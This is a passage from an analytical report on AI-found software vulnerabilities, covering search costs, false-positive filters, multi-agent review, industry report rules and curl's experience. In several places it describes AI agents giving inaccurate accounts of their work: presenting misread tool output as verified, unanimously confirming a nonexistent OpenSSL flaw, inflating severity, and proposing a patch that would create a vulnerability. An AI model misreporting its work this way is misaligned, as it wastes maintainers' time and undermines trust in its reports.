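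Tests on known vulnerabilities give similar results. In one, Galea Curmi and Wilde gave four models 21 files that each contained a known flaw in a C or C++ project. The best model found 17 of the flaws, and the smallest found 4. With extra information about how the code fits together, the scores rose to 19 and 5. The sample is small, and since the flaws were public, a model could have seen some of them in training, which would inflate its score. In ordinary use nobody tells a model which file to read, so recall is probably lower.

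More scans also mean more reports to read. The maintainers of Conduit would have needed many models to approach full coverage, and each would have added its own false reports to the new bugs it found.

### What the search costs

Researchers quote the price of model-based search in several ways, and the amounts differ by a factor of more than ten thousand.

| Search | Cost | Yield | What the price covers |
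|---|---|---|---|
| Conduit, 24 combinations | $0.01 to $2.90 per confirmed vulnerability | 12 to 121 vulnerabilities per scan | Finding, and the model's own second look |
| Revelio, seven fuzzed projects | About $300 in total, $16 per vulnerability | 19 vulnerabilities | Finding, and an input that triggers the fault |
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD | Under $20,000, a few hundred dollars per finding | Several dozen findings | A thousand runs |
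| OpenAI on the Linux kernel | $1.2 million, about $1,270 per vulnerability | 948 vulnerabilities | Finding, validating, testing for exploitability and writing a patch |

The prices for Conduit are so low partly because Galea Curmi and Wilde left out the cost of comparing, reviewing and proving the findings afterwards. Some are also estimates based on list prices. The second-cheapest model, GLM-5.3-Flash, was free when they used it.

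Costs also depend on how much code a system sends to the expensive model. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes a system that first uses conventional analysis to discard functions an attacker's data can't reach. Evaluating the system on eight projects cost $1,461, against an estimated $23,700 without that step. By contrast, some of the tools that Li and colleagues tested cost up to $1,248 for one project and ran for up to 77 hours, though those peaks came from models that are now old.

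Spending more doesn't always find bugs that are worth more. In the Windows test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash spent a twentieth as much as Grok 4.7 and found defects with an estimated bounty value of 68,000 dollars, against 57,500 for Grok. The most capable closed models still found far more than either. The test also showed that any one model can find only so many bugs. Grok and DeepSeek kept submitting reports through the last million tokens of their budgets, but a person reviewing those reports would have found only one new bug from Grok and two from DeepSeek.

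OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes the largest search so far. In a single run over the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, agents confirmed 948 local privilege escalation vulnerabilities, serious flaws that let someone with an ordinary account on a machine gain full control of it. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the agents used an unreleased model specialised in security and built a working attack for each flaw. OpenAI checked its own findings, but the working attacks leave little doubt that the flaws were real.

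At about 1,270 dollars each, these vulnerabilities cost roughly 80 times as much to find as Revelio's, but they may still be a better deal for maintainers. In Pesoli and colleagues' cost model, OpenAI's money covered more than generation. It also covered validation, proof of impact and a first patch, which careless senders leave to the maintainer. At 100 dollars an hour, 1,270 dollars would buy about 13 hours of an expert's time, while curl's team spent at least 30 hours reading reports per confirmed vulnerability in 2025.

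The 1.2 million dollars did not cover triage by the kernel's maintainers. If reviewing each of the 948 flaws and its patch took only an hour, one person would need more than five months of full-time work to review them all.

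## Checking a finding before a maintainer sees it

OpenAI's agents built a working attack for each of the 948 kernel flaws they confirmed. Few senders go that far, and some forward the model's output unchecked. Other checks take less work. The sender can ask a second model to look for errors in the claim, analyze the code to test whether the faulty path could ever run, write a reproducer, search for duplicates or pay an expert to read the finding. Every check lets some false findings through, and most also discard some real bugs.

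### Asking whether the fault can happen

The false warning about the `add_visit` function came from a path on which `shared` was true at one test and false at the next. Du and colleagues tried a filter for this kind of mistake on 433 of Tencent's static-analysis warnings, of which 328 were false. In their filter, a program collects the conditions that must hold for the code to reach the suspected fault. A language model then judges whether those conditions can all hold at once, looking up other code when needed.

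The filter removed 94 to 98% of the false warnings, depending on which of four models it used. It took 13 to 58 seconds per warning on average and cost at most 12 cents, while Tencent's developers need 10 to 20 minutes. Simply asking a model for a verdict removed only 26 to 52% of the false warnings, and it had both the shortest and longest average times of all the methods Du and colleagues tried, at 2 and 110 seconds.

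The filter also dismissed 12 to 25% of the 105 real bugs, depending on the model. If a developer spends 15 minutes on each warning, reading all 433 takes 108 hours. With Claude Opus 4, the filter left about 112 warnings, which would take 28 hours to read, and about 92 of them were real. The reading time per real bug falls from an hour to 18 minutes, but the filter discards 13 real bugs that no one has looked at. Du and colleagues say companies expect such a filter to keep at least 90% of the real bugs, and none of the four versions did. Tencent has up to two rounds of human review, and Du and colleagues suggest that the model could replace one of them.

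### What a filter throws away

In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared three agent systems, each with three models, as filters for warnings from code analysers. An agent system lets a model open files and run commands instead of judging from a single excerpt. One of their test programs stores a visitor's input under one label and a harmless fixed text under another, then builds a system command from the harmless text. Two widely used analysers warned that a visitor could slip in a command, because input went into the store and something came out. Comparing the labels shows that the warning is false. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, dismissed 98% of the false warnings of this type.

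That program comes from the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of 2,740 small Java programs for testing analysers, about half of which contain planted flaws. Xiong and Zhang also used two samples of 50 warnings from real projects, one in Java and one in C and C++. In the table, "discarded" means that the filter classified a real flaw as a false alarm.

| Warnings | Filter | False alarms removed | Real flaws discarded |
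|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Path analysis with Claude Opus 4 | 94% of 328 | 12% of 105 |
| Tencent | Path analysis with GPT-4o | 98% of 328 | 25% of 105 |
| OWASP Benchmark | SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% of 1,303 | 22% of 1,411 |
| Real Java projects | OpenHands with GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Real Java projects | OpenHands with DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |
| Real C and C++ projects | SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 22 | 1 of 28 |

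GPT-5 discarded two-thirds of the real flaws in the Java projects, though it would look like an excellent filter from the third column alone. A filter can remove every false alarm by rejecting everything. Du and colleagues tested an older machine-learning tool that rejected every warning, and it was right 76% of the time because 76% of the warnings were false.

The share of real flaws a filter discards also depends on their type. On the OWASP Benchmark, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 discarded only 1% of the flaws that let an attacker insert database commands, which a reviewer can confirm by following a path through the code. It discarded 77% of weak encryption flaws and 85% of weak hashing flaws (hashing turns data into a short fingerprint, and a weak one is too easy to forge). To recognize these, a reviewer has to know which algorithms are no longer safe. Xiong and Zhang suspect that the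 model often treats such warnings as advice on good practice. A maintainer might agree with some of those decisions, so the benchmark's labels may make the filter look a little worse than it is.

On the C and C++ sample, the agent's accuracy fell from 96% to 44% when it could not open other files. A model recognised 36% of the false alarms whether or not it was given up front all the files that the successful agent had read. The agent's advantage therefore came from investigating step by step.

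A company that filters warnings about its own code may ship the bugs that the filter discards. But when an outsider filters findings before reporting them, the discarded bugs leave the maintainer no worse off than if nobody had searched. It therefore makes sense for people who send unsolicited reports to filter much more harshly than Tencent could.

Human experts set the standard in these comparisons, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. One of the researchers needed about 20 hours to label 48 of the Java warnings, or about 25 minutes each, close to the half hour that Lindner assumed for Contrast Security's findings. For the C and C++ sample, two experienced programmers separately labelled the same 50 warnings and disagreed about seven.

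### An OpenSSL flaw that did not exist

Many systems have a second model check the first model's findings, and some have a panel of models vote. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a case where this failed badly, during a 31-day search for defects in security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard.

The search of OpenSSL, an encryption library, began with more than 80 agents, which reported a weakness in how it handles CMS, a format for encrypted messages. The sender of a CMS message encrypts the content with a key, adds padding (filler in a fixed pattern) to the key, and encrypts the padded key for the recipient. In 1998 the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that if a program reveals whether the padding was valid after decryption, an attacker can gradually work out the key by sending the program many altered messages. The agents concluded that OpenSSL revealed whether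 the padding was valid, and rated the flaw 5.9 out of 10 for severity.

Ten agents assigned to review the claim, including a more capable model acting as arbiter, unanimously confirmed it. Agarwal also writes that all 80-plus agents endorsed it. Then another copy of the model, which had not seen the earlier discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. In the two cases with a wrong key, OpenSSL returned identical values, so an attacker would have learned nothing.

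The agents had assumed that valid padding meant OpenSSL had recovered the real key. That is true of the original message, but if an altered message happens to have valid padding, OpenSSL recovers a wrong key and the content then fails a separate check for tampering. The attacker can't tell this failure from the one caused by invalid padding. Every reviewer made this mistake, and more reviewers of the same kind would probably have made it too.

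A unanimous vote can be weak evidence if the reviewers share a misunderstanding. Suppose that 100 candidates include 20 real flaws, and that each reviewer recognises every real flaw but wrongly accepts 30% of the false ones. If ten reviewers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten accept a particular false claim is 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million, so unanimous approval is nearly proof. But if 10% of the false claims rest on a misunderstanding that all the reviewers share, they will unanimously accept those eight along with the 20 real flaws. About 29% of the unanimously approved findings are then false, and adding another hundred reviewers with the same misunderstanding doesn't change that.

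Language models tend to share mistakes, since they learn from much the same text. Agarwal cites Kim and colleagues, who found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more often if they are more capable. Two other cases in the same search fit this pattern. In one, three agents read the specification of a digital signature method and all got the byte order wrong, until a stronger model that had not seen their reasoning corrected them.

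In the other case, the agents unanimously rejected a real flaw, an overflow in the colour-management library Little CMS, because triggering it seemed to need a 174-megabyte file that nobody could plausibly deliver. Agarwal asked another agent to look for a smaller file, and it found one of 4.8 kilobytes. The flaw now has a CVE record.

### Telling a model to refute the claim

After the OpenSSL mistake, Agarwal made a real test compulsory before disclosure and gradually settled on a fixed procedure:

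1. One agent argues that the candidate is a vulnerability and two others try to refute it. The refuters see the claim without the argument for it, so that a persuasive case can't sway them.
2. Surviving candidates face a larger panel, which includes a more capable model.
3. An agent runs the code to confirm the flaw, and others try to lower its severity rating.
4. A model from a different company reviews what is left, with very little background.

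A person then reviews the remaining candidates. Across the whole search, agents rejected about 135 of some 171 candidates, or 79%. Agarwal estimates that the first step removed 63% of the candidates and the second removed 42% of the rest. The model from another company rejected only about five candidates, but these had already passed the earlier steps. It also found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that models from the first company had approved. In eight of nine measured cases, the reviewers lowered the severity rating, which agrees with Galea Curmi and Wilde's observation that models usually overstate severity.

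The figures are uncertain because Agarwal ran the search alone, changed the method along the way and sorted the rejections into steps afterwards. Nobody tested the procedure with one step removed, so each step's contribution is a guess. The search cost about 250 dollars in subscription fees, not counting the time a person spent choosing targets, overruling bad verdicts and negotiating with maintainers.

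A test was required because agreement was unreliable. For the same reason, the working demonstrations behind DeepSeek V4 Pro's 94.5% score on Conduit are stronger grounds for trusting it than the second model's approval.

### What a reproducer settles

Requiring a reproducer filters out claims about functions that don't exist and faults that can't happen, provided that the reproducer tests the right thing. Agarwal's agents wrote a demonstration for wolfSSL, another encryption library, that seemed to confirm a leak of secret data but had actually detected its own calculation. CNCF warns of a similar mistake, in which a demonstration attacks a copy of the code.

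Even established test programs have faults. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes an audit of 586 OSS-Fuzz fuzz targets, which checked, among other things, whether each one used the library correctly. The audit led to 53 proposed repairs, 45 of which projects had merged or verified. The auditors also caught 14 false positives, so a crash from a target written by a project's own developers is strong but not conclusive evidence of a real bug.

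An agent can also report a test that didn't go as described. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) surveys cases in which agents gave tools the wrong arguments or misread the output, then presented the result as verified. The recipient can catch this by running the reproducer, but has to trust a report that only describes the test.

To catch duplicates, software can group crashes that share a cause, and a search of CVE records and public bug trackers can find known flaws. Ding and colleagues point out that many projects fix vulnerabilities without announcing them, so a model that has learned from old code changes may report an already fixed flaw as new, and the search would miss it. Running the reproducer on the current release would expose most of these cases, because the flaw is no longer there. It would not reveal that someone else had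 already privately reported a bug that is still unfixed.

### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, combined most of these checks in a pilot they announced in November 2026. The pilot's scanning system, Codename MDASH, combines coordinated agents with validation and automated proof. According to InfoQ (2026), Microsoft considers the system around the models more important than any single model.

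Wolf and Cochran announced that the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects. 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the steps. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code, and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. The projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty, which all receive money from a GitHub fund for open-source security.

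The manual checking took about two days per project on average. That is about an hour per report if one person did the work, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers worked both days. A maintainer of ImageMagick said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before work on a fix could start. At that rate, maintainers of the six projects would need 50 to 99 hours in total to read the 99 reports. The raw findings numbered in the "thousands", and even 2,000 of them would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours to read.

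By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported vulnerabilities and released 14 of those fixes. So the projects accepted at least 56% of the reports. The other 44 may be wrong, in dispute or still waiting. A Netty maintainer said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depended on the maintainers' limited time.

This pilot is the best public example of curated reporting, though the companies that ran it also sell AI tools, and Microsoft announced a new security model, MAI Cyber 2, alongside the results. The pilot had no comparison group of projects that received unchecked findings, and the number of real flaws the filters discarded is unknown. Still, volunteer maintainers benefit when Microsoft's employees do the checking.

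A proposed fix needs checking as well. Google's *From finding to fixing* acknowledges that many projects have received AI-generated patches with "net-negative value" once triage and review are counted. Google's answer is CodeMender, an agent that looks for the root cause of an OSS-Fuzz crash and tests whether its patch breaks anything else.

### Rules for senders

Most reports don't come from Microsoft, so some organisations now require strangers to do part of the checking.

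Google's bounty programme for open-source software requires stronger proof for some classes of report, such as a failure that OSS-Fuzz can reproduce or a patch that the project has already merged. In the statement quoted by CSO Online (2026), Google asks for proof and doesn't ban any tool, although the article describes the change as an end to AI-generated submissions. Requiring a merged patch saves time for Google's staff but not for the maintainers, because the project must review the bug before merging the patch.

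Google changed its Android programme too. It now concentrates on Linux kernel flaws in components that Google maintains, unless the sender has "concrete proof", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. It also gives priority to kinds of flaw that are harder for AI tools to detect.

GitHub's *Raising the bar* sets similar rules for reports of flaws in GitHub's own service. Senders may use AI, but they must validate its output and include a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve. GitHub considers a report incomplete if the sender writes that a flaw "could lead to" harm without showing it. GitHub also asks for short reports, because pages of background make the finding hard to spot. If a report leads to a useful fix but shows no significant security risk, the sender gets branded merchandise instead of money.

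Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, screens vulnerability reports by the sender's record. The project usually received six or seven reports a month, but more than 30 arrived between 15 December and 15 January, compared with three in the same weeks a year earlier. The OpenJS Foundation's *AI is stress-testing open source security. It’s time to step up* explains that the project now requires senders to have a minimum Signal, a HackerOne score that reflects how their earlier reports fared.

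The Internet Bug Bounty paid for vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software. HackerOne paused it in March 2026 because AI had increased submissions beyond what the people doing triage could handle, according to Agarwal.

Nobody has yet measured how requiring proof affects the share of reports that are confirmed or the hours that triage takes. Even with good records, this would be hard to measure now, because programmes introduced the rules while the models were improving. If a programme's reports got better in 2026, the cause might be its rules, better models, or the departure of people who were only after the money.

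The experience of the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts Node.js and many other JavaScript projects, suggests a limit to how much work filtering out false reports can save. The foundation's CVE team published 34 records in September 2026, its highest monthly total, even though it stopped all security work on the 17th for a planned break until 6 October to give its volunteers a rest (Gascón, 2026, *Newsletter #017*). Express, one of the six projects in Microsoft's pilot, joined the break. CVE records come from reports that somebody accepted, so a filter for false reports will not reduce that part of the work.

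### Real, reproducible and unimportant

A report can include a working demonstration and still be of no interest to the project. GitHub often receives reports in which a user downloads a malicious repository and a script in it then runs on the user's computer. These reports are often well written and technically accurate, and the demonstration presumably works every time. But Git is designed to run such scripts, and GitHub considers trusting the repository to be the user's decision. GitHub therefore asks senders to show that an attacker can cross a security boundary, which is much harder than making a program misbehave.

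Requiring proof also favours bugs that are easy to demonstrate, such as memory errors that crash a program. A flaw that depends on rare timing or unusual hardware may be real and serious but take weeks to trigger. The requirement will probably stop fewer weak reports as models improve. Revelio found vulnerabilities and the inputs that trigger them for about 16 dollars per vulnerability, so a sender with a good system could submit hundreds of bugs that hardly matter, each with a working reproducer.

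Reputation scores have a different drawback. They can exclude a skilled newcomer who has no record, the kind of loss Oyama and colleagues warned about. The OpenJS Foundation lets newcomers ask about a possible vulnerability in its Slack chat first, but somebody still has to answer them. GitHub's rule is easier for beginners to meet, since anyone can satisfy it with a single well-demonstrated flaw.

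## What happened at curl

curl has tried most of the rules that other organisations now impose on people who send vulnerability reports. It asked them to disclose their use of AI, banned those who sent slop, stopped paying for valid reports, and for one month in 2026 refused to read any. Stenberg published figures along the way, and both sides of the argument about machine-found bugs can use them, sometimes the same figures.

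### Worthless reports, old and new

Most of the reports curl received were worthless even before language models began writing them. The project opened its bug bounty on HackerOne in April 2019 and had received 415 reports by January 2024, according to Stenberg's *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. Of these, 64 (15%) described vulnerabilities, 77 (19%) were mostly about ordinary bugs, and the other 274 described neither. The bad reports had never been a big problem, because the team could usually recognise and discard them quickly.

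Two reports in late 2023 were early signs of the problem. In the autumn, a day before curl was due to disclose a high-severity flaw, someone claimed that the secret code changes had leaked online. The sender said that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had found the leak. Nothing had leaked, and the report mixed up details of older flaws. Stenberg closed it without much work.

The other report took longer. On 28 December a HackerOne user with a decent reputation reported a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way messages between a website and a browser. The report was in good English and included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in nineteen minutes and couldn't find the overflow. He asked where it was, the user replied with more made-up details, and he closed the report that afternoon. He concluded that the better a bad report looks, the more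 time it wastes. In the same post he predicted that AI tools would one day find real flaws, and that even a little human checking would improve their output a lot.

In May 2025, Stenberg announced in a LinkedIn post, reprinted by Willison (2025), that curl would ask every reporter whether they had used AI and would instantly ban anyone who sent slop. He added that the project had still not received a single valid security report made with AI help.

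Two months later Stenberg estimated that AI slop made up about 20% of the year's reports and real vulnerabilities about 5%. He listed 21 examples of slop. Two were about supposed problems with `strcpy`, a standard function for copying text, and one was about a small server in curl's test suite.

AI slop alone can't explain why the share of genuine reports fell from 15% to 5%. Without it, 5 of the remaining 80 reports in every hundred would have been genuine, or about 6%. Stenberg also complained of "human slop", reports that were just as bad and in which he often suspected AI but couldn't be sure. The number of genuine finds had dropped too, from about one vulnerability a month until January 2024 to about one every two months, based on 5% of two reports a week. Some good researchers may have gone elsewhere, or curl may have had fewer flaws left that people could find by the old methods.

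### The first useful lists

According to Stenberg's *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), the first accurate AI-assisted report was the cookie flaw that Google's Big Sleep found in August 2025, three months after his ultimatum. In mid-September Joshua Rogers, a security researcher the team didn't know, reported a real flaw in curl's support for file transfers with Kerberos, a login system. The only reason it didn't get a CVE record was that another bug in the feature made it unreachable. The maintainers removed the feature.

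Rogers then sent them a list of more than 200 suspected problems, found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI-powered code analyser. This surprised Stenberg, because curl already ran several conventional analysers as well as OSS-Fuzz, and its developers dealt with every warning. The maintainers made about 50 fixes from the list. Very few of the remaining items were complete false positives. Many were real but too minor to fix, or described something the maintainers had done on purpose and didn't want to change.

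Stenberg attributes the long list mainly to ZeroPath's ability to read code without building it. People can build curl with many combinations of optional libraries and operating systems, and an ordinary analyser checks only the combination being built. Much of the code that ZeroPath examined had therefore hardly been checked before. One bug it found was a memory leak in login code, where a function returned early and skipped its clean-up. The leak had been there for over a decade.

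More lists followed, including two from Aisle. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, told his mailing list that by 17 October the team had gone through 809 suspected problems and fixed about 15% of them, or about 120. The team had fixed about a quarter of the problems on the first list, so it fixed only about 12% of those on the later lists. Stenberg thought that the easy fixes were mostly done.

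This 15% counts bugs of any kind, whereas the 15% from the bounty years counts only vulnerabilities. Stenberg was delighted with the lists even though more than four out of five items led to no change in the code. He found that even the items he dismissed often taught him something. It must also have helped that nearly everything came from two people the team could talk to. Because curl normally fixes several hundred bugs per release, Stenberg was careful not to oversell the result and called the new tools an evolutionary step.

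### The end of the bounty

Meanwhile, the slop kept coming. In January 2026 Stenberg announced that the bounty would stop at the end of the month. According to Stenberg in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, it had paid more than 100,000 dollars for 87 vulnerabilities. The share of reports that were confirmed had dropped below 5% in 2025. He blamed AI slop, human reporters doing worse than ever, and a growing eagerness to find fault with curl without helping to improve it.

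curl also moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub, and a month later it moved them back. GitHub sent the full text of each secret report by email, as Stenberg (2026) complained in *curl security moves again*. It also gave the team no way to publish rejected reports, label slop or exchange comments that the reporter couldn't see. HackerOne became the official address again on 1 March, still without any payment.

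In between, the number of reports had dropped sharply. Stenberg didn't know whether the end of the bounty or the new reporting address had caused it. The return to HackerOne might have settled the question, but the reports changed at the same time. They came in faster than ever, and most of them were good. Ending the bounty may have driven away some of the worst senders, but better tools would also explain the improvement, and curl's figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

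### High-quality chaos

By 22 April 2026, curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16% of them described vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*. Nearly every sender used AI. When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other projects had noticed the same thing, people from 27 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said yes. He called the poll unscientific.

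The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to its pre-2024 level, but the rest of the reports had changed. Up to November 2026, ordinary bugs made up about 43% of the year's vulnerability reports, so nearly 60% described something real, compared with 34% in the bounty's first years. This made the work harder. The team could quickly reject the earlier bogus reports, but it has to understand a real bug before it can decide that the bug isn't a vulnerability, and then somebody has to fix it.

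On 14 May, a public holiday in Sweden, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours. Two years earlier, that many would have taken two months to arrive, as Stenberg (2026) noted in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. The team hurried through them because it didn't know when it would next get so many in a day.

By late May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, already a record. He had long worked 50 hours a week plus late nights, but his wife now told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. He said that the team could ignore the reports and that the pressure came from conscience and pride. He asked companies that use curl to pay for more developers, but said he didn't expect them to.

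However, he also wrote in the same post that every reported problem led to a fix, and that almost nobody was finding anything terrible. All the vulnerabilities of the past few years had been of low or medium severity, and the last high-severity one dated from October 2023.

### One vulnerability from Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was so good at finding security flaws that it would at first limit access to selected organisations. The curl team was offered access through a Linux Foundation project but never received it, so someone who already had access scanned the code for them. The results arrived on 6 May, with five findings labelled "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

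The curl security team spent some hours reviewing the five vulnerabilities that Anthropic's model reported. It confirmed one, which it rated low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false positives about behaviour that curl's documentation already described. The scan also found about twenty bugs that the model had not classified as vulnerabilities, with almost no false positives among them.

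Sceptics often repeat Stenberg's conclusion that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. In the same post, he wrote that AI-powered analysers find security flaws significantly better than any older analyser did, and that projects that don't use them leave those flaws for attackers to find. Mythos was searching code that had just been through checks by other AI tools, which had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months, and probably to a dozen or more CVE records.

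The result is weak evidence about the model either way because it comes from one scan by one person, and a reader suggested in the comments that more attempts might have found more. Other people did find more, and the June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium and fourteen of low severity, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*.

### A month without reports

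The curl team then accepted no vulnerability reports by any route from 1 July to 3 August 2026, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. Only customers with paid support contracts could still get help. When asked what would happen in an emergency, Stenberg answered that the team would read about it in August.

It went very well for the maintainers, according to Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026). Within days they felt less burdened and returned to reviewing new features and tidying up code they had neglected. One person emailed him a vulnerability report anyway, and he ignored it. Because curl issues its own CVE numbers, it must follow the CVE programme's rules, which require an answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws. He said that someone higher up in the programme could step in if necessary, but nobody had to.

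The July pause is the closest thing to an experiment in not reviewing reports, and it did no visible harm. Stenberg wrote that he couldn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything, but that it would surprise him if they had. He also inferred that commercial users weren't worried, because no company bought a support contract to be covered during July. That inference is weak, because two weeks' notice gives a company little time to buy anything. Anyone who found a flaw in July could still report it in August, so the pause can't show what would happen if nobody ever read the reports.

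### Twenty-two vulnerabilities, one of them serious

The release after the pause, on 2 September, came with ten CVE records, one of them for a companion tool called wcurl. The next release was due at the end of October, but the team brought it forward to the 14th because of a single report. That release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, more than any before it, and Stenberg announced that one of them was high severity. It was only the third flaw in curl with that rating since 2021.

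In April he guessed that curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. In late May he counted about 30 for the first half of the year, including 12 that were still waiting. The number waiting then grew to 18, and the next two releases added 32 more, bringing the total to nearly 70 by mid-October.

The high-severity flaw is the best argument for reading the reports. Its report presumably involved AI, since every report curl received in those months did to some extent. It came four months after his remarks in May, which could reasonably have led a reader to decide that the reports contained only minor flaws and that the team could skip them. It arrived the same way as the trivial ones, and nobody could have identified it as serious without reading the report.

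It is less clear how much review was needed to catch this flaw. The team can quickly place over 90% of submissions below high severity. If it had only checked whether each report could be high severity and set aside those that couldn't, it would probably have caught the flaw with a fraction of the work. The October policy moves partway toward this approach.

### Why curl doesn't just ignore them

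Since 26 October curl has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public. If somebody reports one through HackerOne, the team closes the report, publishes it, and asks the sender to file it again on GitHub. The main purpose was to spread the work over more people. Stenberg also said that whenever curl announces a batch of fixes, many researchers use language models to look for similar mistakes nearby or gaps in the repairs. Making the fixes public from the start lets those researchers find such problems before the release, and lets operating system makers follow the repairs earlier.

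Critics warned him that someone might mistake a severe flaw for a minor one and publish it. He thought this unlikely because reporters almost never understate a problem.

The team also discussed dismissing all low-severity reports. Stenberg rejected this because the CVE programme lets reporters appeal, and if curl refuses to give a real vulnerability a CVE number, another organisation will assign one. The team had already spent four months corresponding about the certificate bug from December 2025, even though the team was right. Stenberg can still refuse more of the far-fetched cases, such as the bizarre combinations of options that models put together. He also wants to refuse faults that occur every time, because any developer whose program triggered one would notice at once.

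Many people who object to AI on principle suggested ignoring the slop and not letting the big AI companies run the project. Stenberg answered on 22 October that a proven vulnerability endangers users however somebody found it. He no longer calls these reports "slop", because the word implies that they are wrong. He acknowledged that no law obliges the project to fix its flaws, but curl has paying customers and a reputation to protect.

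His argument is convincing for reports of vulnerabilities. It is harder to apply to the much larger number of reports that turn out to describe something else, because the team has to read a report to know which kind it is.

### Forty-five findings from OSS Scanner

The November batch from Anthropic's OSS Scanner is unusually good evidence because curl judged all the claimed vulnerabilities at once and published every verdict. Max Dymond, a curl maintainer, had applied to the service in late October. On 5 November, an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, of which Anthropic rated one medium and 44 low. The email also listed 23 findings that Anthropic classed as ordinary bugs, which the team has not yet examined.

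Each finding came with its own report and a reproducer, and many came with a suggested patch. Stenberg filed the 45 reports on GitHub one by one, with some scripting and a lot of manual work, and spread this over several days to spare his colleagues. They then worked hard to reach a first verdict on each:

- five were vulnerabilities, all low, including the one that Anthropic had rated medium;
- 36 were "just a bug";
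- three were not bugs;
- one was the reverse of the truth. curl's code was right, and the suggested patch would have created the very vulnerability that the report warned about.

Depending on the question, the same batch looks dreadful or excellent.

| Question | Findings that pass | Share of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Does curl agree that it is a vulnerability? | 5 | 11% |
| Does curl also agree with Anthropic's severity rating? | 4 | 9% |
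| Is there a real problem in the code? | 41 | 91% |
| Had the team dealt with the problem by 18 November? | 30 | 67% |

The subject line of Anthropic's email announced 45 security vulnerabilities, but only five of the findings were vulnerabilities, and those were small. Vulnerability reports take precedence over everything else at curl, so a maintainer who drops other work for 45 of them and finds five small problems has reason to be annoyed. If Anthropic had sent the same findings under the heading "45 bugs", hardly anyone would have complained about the accuracy. Judged as bug reports, they were more accurate than what conventional analysers usually produce.

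The difference also shows up in review time. At 1.5 person-hours per report, the low end of Stenberg's 2025 estimate, the team would have spent about 68 hours on the batch, or 13.5 hours for each vulnerability and about 1.6 for each real problem.

### A moving threshold

The 11% figure is partly a result of curl's stricter threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities, which the project has been raising. It now treats many improbable problems that it would once have accepted as vulnerabilities as ordinary bugs. Stenberg gives this as a reason for caution.

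His other figures allow a rough estimate of how much difference the new threshold could make. Among earlier reports in 2026, around 15% were vulnerabilities and 43% ordinary bugs, so about a quarter of the real problems counted as vulnerabilities. In the OSS Scanner batch it was 5 out of 41, or an eighth. At the earlier ratio, curl would have confirmed about eleven vulnerabilities, or 24% of the batch. Some of the gap must come from the new threshold. The rest may come from the findings, which could have been more trivial than those human reporters choose to send. The published numbers don't show how much each contributed.

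The share of reports that are confirmed therefore depends on the project's rules as well as on the reports, so curl's figures from before and after the autumn of 2026 are not strictly comparable. If the maintainers keep tightening the rules, the share will fall even if the reports don't get any worse.

### Long reports, rough patches and bugs nobody met

Stenberg's other complaints would apply even if every report were confirmed. The reports were just as long for simple problems as for complicated ones. He thinks people still write much better reports than AI does. He had explained in October that in a good report, a person sums up the problem briefly in the first paragraph and attaches the rest.

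Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and then write the fix. Maintainers can't skip this review, because accepting the patch for the reversed finding would have put a new vulnerability into curl. That risk is easy to overlook when 41 of 45 reports point to something real.

He also remarked that no user had ever run into such problems. People report a bug when curl does something they didn't expect, whereas these findings were more theoretical and, in many cases, less important as a result. That seems a fair reason to give the 36 ordinary bugs low priority. It is a weaker reason for the five vulnerabilities, because attackers deliberately create situations that ordinary users never encounter.

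Still, the team had dealt with 30 of the 41 problems within two weeks of the email. The maintainers probably thought the bugs were worth addressing, although they may also have acted because a public report with a working reproducer is awkward to leave open.

Stenberg wrote that curl had joined the service willingly and might reconsider if the findings stayed this trivial. Leaving would not remove the bugs, though, and he added in the same post that if Anthropic hadn't reported them, other people with capable tools would probably have found and reported them separately.

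## Duplicate reports and secrecy: the Linux kernel and other projects

Several people often find the same bug in the Linux kernel, sometimes on the same day. Each reports it privately and can't see the others' reports, so the maintainers may read several accurate reports to make one fix.

### The kernel's security list

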